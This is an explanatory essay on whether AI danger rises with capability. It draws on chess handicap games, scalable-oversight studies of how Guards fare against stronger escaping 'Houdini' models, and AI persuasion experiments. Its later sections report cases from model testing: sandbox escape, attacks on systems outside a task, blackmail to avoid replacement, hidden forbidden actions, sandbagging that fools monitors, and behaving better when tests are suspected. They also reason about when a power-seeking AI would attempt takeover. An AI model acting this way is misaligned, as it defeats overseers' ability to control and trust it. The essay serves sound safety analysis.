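Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the points, and one rated 800 above can expect 99%. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* put Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned by playing against itself, above 3,600 in January 2025. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, was rated 2,833. With that gap, Carlsen could expect little more than one point from a hundred games against the program, although the ratings of programs and people are only loosely comparable because they rarely play each other.

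Such one-sided games don't show how much the extra skill is worth. Measuring that requires the stronger player to start with a handicap, or "odds", such as a missing piece. The handicap that makes the match even measures how many resources the skill can replace.

### Chess with missing pieces

In November 2025, players at a Jerusalem chess club faced versions of the chess engine Leela adapted for odds games. Each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to play seriously. Leela began 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). It scored 71% of the points against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a rating of 2321 for Leela without its rook. Its corresponding rating against the titled players was higher, at 2417.

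In three-minute (blitz) games, the chess engine Leela played without a rook and beat grandmasters from the world's top 50 by 39 wins to 9, with 11 draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a larger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight. Of the masters and grandmasters who tried to win a series at this handicap, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

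The table gives the approximate human rating at which each match would be even. The last column is 3,600 minus that rating, so it is only a rough guide to the skill gap the handicap cancels out.

| Leela's handicap | Time for each person | Human rating for an even match | Skill gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2600 | 1,000 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2400 | 1,200 |
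| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2900 | 700 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 2580 | 1,020 |

In slow chess, a rating advantage of about 1,000 points makes up for a missing knight, and about 1,200 points for a missing rook. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the odds project, values a missing knight at about three pawns and a missing rook at about four, so making up for the fourth pawn's worth of material takes roughly another 200 points.

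Time to think matters as much as material. When the chess engine Leela started without a rook, it performed almost 600 rating points worse in slow games than in blitz. In a 60-move game, the slow time limit gives a human opponent about 24 times as long to think as blitz does. Defenders of a computer network are likewise worse off against a faster attack.

People can also reduce a stronger player's advantage by keeping the game simple. In January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, then 60, beat Leela 4.5–3.5 in slow games at knight odds. He won the first two by locking the pawns together, which left Leela little room for complications, and later accepted draws from good positions to protect his lead. The winners in Jerusalem likewise exchanged pieces until they reached an endgame they knew how to win. They had to play very precisely. Nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%,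 and some people lost with scores of 90% to 92%.

### How Leela learned to win from behind

Until recently, these handicaps looked much too large for a program to overcome. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, according to Marcogio9's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). In March 2024, the ordinary version of Leela lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara at knight odds, in games with a shorter time limit than standard. After its developers trained networks specially for odds games, Leela beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5. It later beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

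Extra computation alone did not produce this improvement. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent and varied how many positions Leela examined before each move.

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search looks for the move that works best against strong replies. When a player starts without a queen, every move loses against strong replies, so searching more deeply doesn't help find the move most likely to lead a weaker opponent into a mistake. Joshi's version stops refining its estimate of the opponent's replies after examining them a few times, so the estimate still includes the mistakes a weaker player makes. It uses the rest of the computation to plan around those mistakes.

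An AI system that was generally better at planning than people might therefore still do badly from a weak position if it couldn't predict their mistakes. The results also show that a barrier can last for years without being a fundamental limit. A grandmaster with an extra knight was safe against chess programs partly because hardly anyone had trained a program to play a knight down.

### Positions that no skill can save

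*Intelligence risk and distance to endgame*, a forum post, points out that intelligence is no use in a bad enough position. Its author expects to lose an ordinary game to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but to win with a king and rook against its lone king. The side with the rook can force a win from there in at most 16 moves. Similarly, a hostile AI could be able to outthink everyone but lack the resources to win.

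A commenter replies with a different game. The board has 10,000 squares on each side, and the rules are so complicated that nobody remembers them all. The person starts with 80,000 pieces and the computer with five. After five turns, the person has 79,999 pieces. The computer has 13, because it used moves that duplicate pieces, including one the person had never heard of.

The real world is more like this game than like a chess endgame, since nobody has a full list of the moves available in it. In July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face used security holes that neither company knew about. A program can also multiply its pieces by copying itself or earning money to rent more computers. But the reply assumes that the duplicating moves exist and that the computer can make them faster than the person can capture its pieces, which is what people disagree about. An AI may be close to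 the lone king's position if an engineer can switch off the computer it runs on, but not if it has thousands of rented servers.

### Supervision as a game between unequal players

If people can't check a very capable AI system, they might have a weaker AI they trust supervise it. Researchers call this scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard.

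The researchers give each model a rating for every role and compare it with the model's general rating. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On that scale, a gap of 400 points means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

Engels and colleagues expect a model's skill at a game to change in three stages as its general rating g rises. Below some level g₁, the model can't really play, and its skill stays at a low plateau. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its skill rises by α points for each point of general rating. Above g₂, the model has learned everything that helps, and its skill stays at a high plateau.

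Researchers tested this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one, two, three or four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next of these numbers, and then 21, so a child who knows this strategy and goes first would beat even a superintelligence every time. The weakest language models played badly, more capable ones played steadily better, and those that had found the strategy could not improve further.

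The four games that imitate supervision are harder. The table gives the Guard's estimated chance of success when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
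| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The Guard can work in stages, first checking a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for a stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so extra stages help only if the game favours the Guard. Suppose α is 1 for both sides and the Guard has an even chance against a Houdini 400 points above it. If it first checks a model 200 points above it, each of the two stages has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. If the game gave the Guard no advantage, a single stage would succeed 9% of the time and two stages only 6%.

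Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure of the four, but it represents almost no protection, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In Wargames, more capable Houdinis hardly did better than weaker ones, so the low figure there probably reflects how hard it is to be the Guard in that story more than the skill gap. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding working ones.

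The figures are extrapolations from the fitted ratings and assume that no model reaches a plateau. The models were playing assigned roles, and a model that can describe a clever escape may not be able to carry one out. The differences between the games are therefore more informative than any single percentage. As models became more capable, the Guards improved more than the Houdinis in Mafia but less in Backdoor Code.

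Even a high success rate may not be enough if supervisors have to succeed with every new generation of AI. If each generation has an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance of keeping control of them all falls below half after seven generations. If each has a 1% chance, it takes 69 generations to fall that far.

### What the plateaus mean for the risk curve

An attacker's rating in the game has to rise by about 760 points for it to go from winning 10% of the time to winning 90%. That requires a gain of about 250 points in general rating if α is 3, but more than 3,000 if α is a quarter. The same advance in AI could therefore make one kind of attack reliable and leave another almost as unlikely to succeed as before.

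The high plateau limits how dangerous an attacker can become. If the plateau is 200 points above the defender's rating, the attacker never wins more than about 76% of the time, however intelligent it is. Danger from that kind of attack would follow an S-shaped curve that levels off well below certain defeat for the defender.

However, an AI system trying to take over could avoid games where its advantage is small and look for one with a steep slope and a high ceiling. The danger at each level of capability would then depend mostly on the defenders' worst game. Defenders also have some choice of game, because they usually build the system that the attacker has to beat. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of supervision in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from extra intelligence than the Houdini does.

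Chess also shows that a plateau against equally strong opponents can hide rapid progress against weaker ones who have more pieces. The best programs now draw most of their games against each other (Hindustan Times, *Black is OK. White has a problem*), so extra skill makes little difference to those results. Yet over the past two years, programs have become much better at beating people despite starting with fewer pieces.

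### Reasons for returns to diminish

Chess rewards intelligence unusually well because both players can see the whole board and nothing happens by chance. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above people in almost every field. Their main argument comes from chaos theory, which studies systems where tiny differences grow until they change the outcome.

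Heninger (2023) uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as a bumper. A player who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict three or four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely would add only eight or nine. Quantum physics prevents any player, however intelligent, from doing much better than that.

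The same arithmetic limits weather forecasts and perhaps predictions about people. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that some of what happens in human brains is unpredictable, however intelligent the observer. If so, no AI could use one carefully chosen sentence to an engineer to set off a long, exactly planned chain of events that ends in its release.

However, a plan doesn't have to depend on long predictions. Someone who wants a pinball in a particular place can pick it up and put it there. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* says that good control usually means avoiding situations that demand a genius. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another commenter expects a capable AI to suggest plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that nobody can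 forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead, but denies that such limits would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. Chaos rules out certain plans, but it doesn't show that people are already close to the best possible planners.

Slow experiments may be a greater obstacle. If doctors need to know how a drug affects patients after five years, even a perfect scientist has to wait five years. By Amdahl's law, a project that spends a fifth of its time waiting for such results can become at most five times as fast. A better scientist could still choose more useful experiments, run many at once or get by with fewer. Waiting also slows an AI that is designing drugs much more than one that is looking for security holes in software, where a test may take seconds.

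Missing information also limits intelligence. A perfect poker player can't see the other players' cards and will lose many hands, but it will usually win over a long evening because it makes better use of what everyone can see. An AI would be in a similar position if it could make many attempts, with little at stake in each, and needed only one to succeed. If it had a single chance, it would be much more exposed to bad luck.

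### Persuasion as a test

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already perform close to the limit at some tasks where much of the outcome depends on chance. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

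*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion so far. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
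|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect then rose to 9.7 points, though the increase could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. No individual persuader in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI.

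The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

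People seem close to a limit if we compare persuaders message for message. Tripling the number of claims added only about four points. If that pattern continued, another four points would take more than a hundred claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes. But the AI still had a large advantage, because it could do in a second what takes a person much longer. It could also hold many such conversations at once.

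The experiments don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because changing an opinion about public policy usually requires no sacrifice. In the closest test, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But donating a few pence to help children is very different from giving a stranger the company's passwords.

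The effects also faded. At a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, but if it needed an employee to approve a single request, the effect would have to last only a few minutes.

### How much room there is above human level

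Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think there is ample room for AI to outperform people without being all-knowing. *The Problem*, a MIRI essay, gives physical reasons to expect this. Transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire, and computers can have far more working memory. The birth canal limited how large human brains could grow, whereas a developer can often just connect more chips. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

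The figure for transistors exaggerates the advantage, since a brain uses billions of neurons at once and a computer may need many operations to imitate one of them. But a far smaller speed advantage would still matter. In chess, the difference between slow and blitz time limits is worth about 500 to 600 rating points. A program that chose moves as well as a given person, but thought 24 times as fast, would therefore score about 95% against that person at blitz. Even if AI systems could never think much better than people, faster systems could still far outperform people in any timed contest.

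Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that AI is already close to being able to escape. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that escape would take only a "bump in AI capabilities" beyond what companies are prepared for. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this plausible for weakly guarded systems, although the agents involved never copied their own model files to outside computers. An escaped system would still begin far behind people in computing power, money and control of physical things, and nobody knows how many rating points that handicap is worth.

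## Newer models that behave better and could do more harm

Skill at escaping or winning a contest matters less if a system hardly ever tries to do anything harmful. The risk curve could level off, or even fall, if more capable models misbehaved much less often. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their newer models misbehave less, but Anthropic thinks one of them is still more dangerous than earlier models.

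### Anthropic's best-behaved and riskiest model

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and behaviour, for Claude Mythos Preview. It describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far by a significant margin, but also as the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk".

Anthropic uses the example of a mountain guide to explain how the danger from a model can grow even if it misbehaves less often. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and end up in more dangerous places. Similarly, a more capable model does more damage when it misbehaves. It often solves problems in ways an ordinary user can't easily follow, and because it usually works well, people give it more access and watch it less.

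Some of the incidents during testing fit this explanation. A simulated user asked an earlier version of the model to escape from its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model got past a restriction on its internet access and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it published details of its method on several obscure public websites. In another case, a researcher asked the model to stop one test, and it shut down other people's similar tests despite warnings to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, earlier versions did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

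Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during its staff's use of the model. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model, and the company changed the training in response. But even those versions were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The incidents were worse mainly because the newer model could do more and had more access.

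Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separately assesses how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed. It concludes, by judgement rather than calculation, that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company has little to gain from admitting that its new model is riskier, so that admission is easier to believe than its praise for the model's behaviour.

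The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects to Anthropic's mountain guide analogy because climbers choose to take the risk. It instead compares people to passengers on a plane with AI as the engine. The objection is fair about who bears the danger, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's reasoning about why the danger grew.

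### Fewer attempts, more successes

An invented example shows how much propensity has to fall to make up for greater ability. A company's first model does 1,000 tasks a year without supervision. It attempts something harmful in one task out of 100, and 2% of its attempts succeed. Propensity halves with each new generation, while the success rate rises. The last two columns show the number of successful attempts per year if the company keeps giving its models 1,000 tasks a year, and if it doubles the number of tasks with each generation.

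| Generation | Tasks with a harmful attempt | Attempts that succeed | Successes with 1,000 tasks | Successes if tasks double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 100 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1 in 200 | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 1 in 400 | 80% | 2 | 8 |
| Fourth | 1 in 800 | 95% | 1.2 | 9.5 |

In the last column, the second model is ten times as dangerous as the first. Its propensity is half as high, but its ability is ten times as high and it has twice as many opportunities (½ × 10 × 2 = 10). Propensity would have had to fall to a twentieth of the first model's level to keep the danger the same.

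If the number of tasks stays constant, the danger peaks at the third generation. A success rate can't go above 100%, so once it gets close, further drops in propensity reduce the danger. This produces a humped curve without any special assumption about how AI systems behave. But the hump disappears if the company gives each new model twice as much work as the last. The table also counts every success as equally harmful, so it understates the danger if more capable models do more damage each time.

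OpenAI's figures for its own models suggest that better behaviour and greater capability can come close to offsetting each other. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with two models. A monitor flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misbehaviour in 73 of them and GPT-6 Astra in 34, a fall of just over half. On Irregular's tests with real products, however, Astra succeeded two and a half times as often as Sol. Multiplying the two changes gives a rise in danger of about a sixth, before counting any extra access. The calculation is crude, because most of the misbehaviour in the coding tasks did not involve breaking into software.

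### Two tests that disagree about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model at launch in September 2026, and most of the tests in the system card support this. In one test, the model encounters a warning or a refusal while doing office work. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, a message board encourages the model to take actions such as disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

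After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI designed a test in which it gave the models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby service that wasn't part of the task. A model that couldn't solve the task honestly could attack the service instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did this in 48% of runs and Astra in none. Sol's rate was 55% when it reasoned for as long as possible, according to the system card.

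AISI got nearly the opposite result. It tested how often the models carried out supply-chain attacks, which harm a target by tampering with software it relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, although the targets were outside its task. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The test was a simulation in which other AI models wrote the responses, so the attacks harmed nobody.

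| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The hardest ExploitGym problems | Hard cyber problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve |
| Off-limits target | A planted service close to the task | Outside software on a simulated internet |
| What counted | A substantial attack, successful or not | A completed attack |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

One important difference between the tests is that OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks. OpenAI's test therefore mostly measures propensity, but AISI's rates also depend on ability, since the attack was long and could include inventing fake identities and winning the trust of the software's developers. Suppose both models tried in 30% of AISI's runs. If Sol completed 21% of its attempts and Astra completed 97%, their rates would be almost exactly the ones AISI found. A difference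 in ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because Astra made no attempts in OpenAI's test.

The shortcuts were also different. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and taking the flag from a planted service is an obvious way to cheat. Attacking outside software to solve a hard problem may look more like persistence. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on tests like this one, but Astra may still have learned to avoid obvious cheating without learning to leave outside systems alone.

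Clear instructions made the behaviour much less common. In results that OpenAI included in the system card, Astra showed it in 60 of 499 runs of AISI's test when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when AISI's testers made it clearer that the internet was off limits. A user who forgets to state a limit could therefore get very different behaviour from one who remembers.

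Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person reading these requests would presumably have stopped some of the attacks by saying no.

Both results can therefore be correct. Astra seems less likely than Sol to take some forbidden shortcuts, and better at completing an attack once it starts one. Neither test shows how often the models would do these things in ordinary use, because both were run with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off, on tasks that tempt a model to break the rules. Astra could also still attack such a service occasionally, even though OpenAI recorded no attacks in 300 runs. A model that attacked in 1% of runs would have about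 a 5% chance of making no attacks in 300.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but, according to Reuters, shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for more capable models. The two explanations are compatible, since a less reliable model needs stronger safeguards.

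This is evidence against a steady fall in propensity from one model to the next, but it isn't decisive. GPT-6.1 may have broken rules more often than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer's incidents.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi reports is level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model attacked the Zero Energy network faster, which shows that it is more capable. But the testers had told it to attack, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem that kept it from releasing GPT-6.1.

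### When a model suspects a test

If models behave better when they suspect a test, a newer model can appear safer just because it recognises more tests, even if it behaves no better in real use. Suppose two models never misbehave when they suspect a test, and misbehave in 10% of tasks otherwise. The older model recognises half of all tests, so it misbehaves in 5% of tests. The newer one recognises 95%, so it misbehaves in 0.5%. The newer model misbehaves a tenth as often in tests, but both misbehave in 10% of real tasks if neither ever mistakes real work for a test.

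A 2025 experiment suggests that whether a model believes it is being tested can have a large effect on its behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. When they asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. Because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion, other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

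Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra raised the possibility of being in a test in 51% of samples when it reasoned for as long as possible. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol did so in 36 of 100, so Astra's rate was more than 99% lower. But Apollo had only three days for its testing, and it said in a statement quoted by Transformer that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way because the model was so aware of being in a test.

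To check how much this matters, OpenAI removed the replayed coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, which Astra's did in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is fairly good evidence of a real improvement on coding work, but the check misses any suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't write down.

Anthropic examined the activity inside Mythos Preview to check whether the model suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't write this down. The company found signs that the model was considering this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests. It had not used this method on older models, so we can't tell whether the share is rising. Anthropic also reports "concerning hints" of test awareness in a later model, Claude Opus 4.8.

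A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes noticed that the internet wasn't real. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody would get hurt, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. However, models from other companies have attacked real systems that they mistook for parts of a simulation, so a model that attacks only when it believes nothing is real could still harm people.

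Tests can also miss behaviour simply because it is rare or hard to reproduce. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview as a coding agent, it spent 24 hours testing the model's behaviour. The tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only during later use. Some of it was very rare, and the tests had trouble imitating the long working sessions in which it occurred.

### Why danger might peak at middling capability

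One argument that danger rises and then falls with capability is that a moderately capable system may cause accidents that a better one would avoid. A system that can delete a database but doesn't understand what depends on it is more dangerous than one that can't find the database, and perhaps more dangerous than one that would check first. OpenAI's office tests fit the fall in danger. Without extra instructions, Sol did something destructive in 2.9% of the relevant cases and Astra never did. But people let more reliable systems run more important things, so accidents may become rarer but worse on average.

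Another argument is that waiting may be a bad strategy for an AI that wants power if it expects its developers to replace it. AI companies replace their best models more often than once a year. In the earlier example, an AI had a 1% chance of taking over now and a 50% chance in five years, so it did better to wait. That assumed it would still be running in five years. If it has a 70% chance of being replaced each year, it has only about a 0.2% chance of lasting that long, and waiting gives it about a 0.1% chance of success. An attempt now, with a 1% chance, is then more likely to succeed.

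This would produce many failed attempts by moderately capable systems. More capable systems would make fewer, since they could wait or would succeed sooner. Visible incidents would then peak at moderate capability, but the danger might not peak there, because one successful takeover would be far worse than many failures. Failed attempts would also give people useful warnings. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that expects its successor to share its aims, since it could leave the attempt to the successor.

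Another reason for hope is that very capable systems may not pursue any harmful goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, examines whether models fail the same way each time. It divides a model's errors into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which doesn't. It defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has an incoherence of zero, while one that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow, but right on average, has an incoherence of one.

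Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several cases larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They therefore expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make takeover less likely, since a takeover requires many steps towards the same end.

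However, the paper doesn't show that harm falls as capability rises. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise while random and systematic errors both decrease, or while both increase. Random failures can also do great harm in a system that controls something important. And a group of agents may be more consistent than any of its members. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept up a joint effort for days, partly because they could leave each other notes.

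### Why danger might keep rising

Better concealment could make more capable models more dangerous even if they rarely misbehaved, and it makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic trusts Mythos Preview partly because its earlier models weren't good enough at concealment to hide a harmful goal through months of heavy use, so people would probably have noticed one. Mythos Preview came from a broadly similar process, so it probably has no such goal either. But Anthropic gives this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was unusually large. It also accepts that a model could have harmful goals and not act on them to avoid getting caught.

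OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning, and it has more control over what it does write. When testers told it to do badly on purpose without getting caught, it could fool the monitors meant to detect this. Transformer quotes the company's conclusion that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". There is no evidence that Astra does badly on purpose without being told to, and it still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require.

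Newer models are not better at every kind of concealment. In Irregular's tests, Astra was no better than Sol at hiding its actions from a network's defences. A model might therefore learn to hide its intentions from its developer well before it can hide a break-in from a security team.

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on harmful motives, ability to cause harm and ability to evade monitors, then multiplied the three scores. The result had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models completed harmful tasks undetected in simulations. Capability alone didn't explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evasion. The monitor was GPT-4.1, a much older model, so a better one might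 have caught more.

The same study has some evidence that capability itself can raise propensity. Several versions of Qwen were more capable with written reasoning switched on than without it, but they also scored higher for harmful motives. This comparison is useful because less changes at once than between one product and the next. When Anthropic or OpenAI releases a better-behaved model, its behaviour reflects both its greater capability and the company's alignment work since the last one. If that work explains the whole improvement, propensity could rise again at a company that does less of it. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, expects misalignment to become more likely as capability increases.

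Averages can also hide a change in the kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview rarely starts to undermine its safeguards. But when outside testers gave it a record that showed it already doing so, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. If a model started half as often but was twice as likely to continue once it had started, sustained undermining would be as common as before, but a test that counted only how often models started would show an improvement.

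## Numbers and thresholds for how danger rises

Propensity, access and skill can all change from one model to the next, and hardly anyone has put numbers on their combined effect. Ryan Greenblatt had done so by mid-2025, in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*. He guesses how dangerous AI would be at three levels of capability and gives three reasons why the danger would rise.

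### Three reasons for the rise

Greenblatt expects more capable systems to be more likely to strategically deceive their developers and work against them, without anyone noticing this or training it out. He thinks they will do more reasoning that people can't read. More of their ability will come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which he thinks makes misalignment more likely.

As AI systems improve, people will also use them more, give them more access and check their work less, because doing so is productive. People now limit access mainly because the systems aren't good enough to make heavy use worthwhile.

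Finally, more capable systems are better at gaining power. A system could quietly weaken its company's security or safety research while doing its normal job, or it could escape. An escaped system would still have to outcompete people to take over, which Greenblatt considers difficult even if the company had been as reckless as possible.

These reasons correspond roughly to propensity, affordances and ability. Their effects multiply, so if each grew a little less than threefold, the danger would grow about twentyfold.

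They also influence each other. In the discussion under *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, one commenter points out that people can supervise weak systems fairly well during training, but as supervision gets worse, its flaws produce misaligned systems. Another doubts that we can separate the access people give an AI from the power it takes. A manager can arrange a company's affairs so that the chief executive feels forced to hand over more authority, and an AI might do the same.

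The evidence that more capable models are more prone to misbehave is mixed. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the scores of four recent Claude models on Anthropic's automated test of misalignment. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the larger models misbehaved less, although they may be better at recognising tests. Greenblatt's point about unreadable reasoning has held up better. OpenAI's leaders write in *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

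### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt measures capability by how much AI speeds up AI research. He measures danger by converting all the expected harm, including harms smaller than an AI takeover, into the chance of a takeover that would be equally bad.

| Effect of AI on AI research | Danger | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as fast | 0.25% | – |
| 10 times as fast | 5% | 20-fold, or 4.75 percentage points |
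| Fully automated | 25% | 5-fold, or 20 percentage points |

The danger grows fastest in proportion at first, and fastest in percentage points later. Greenblatt doesn't say how much full automation would speed up research, but this pattern holds per doubling of research speed if full automation makes research between 19 and about 1,600 times as fast.

Between the first two rows, each doubling of speed multiplies the danger by about 5.6. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Extending the trend down to that speed gives a danger of about 0.1%, but this is only a rough guide because METR and Greenblatt may measure speed differently.

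Greenblatt's estimates stop at 25%, so they can't show whether the curve levels off. An S-shaped curve that ends near 100% is steepest around 50%, which is beyond the last estimate.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The figures are the judgement of one researcher, Greenblatt, who calls them very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems, such as whether people can still read their reasoning. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants helped to shape, describes quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open area of research.

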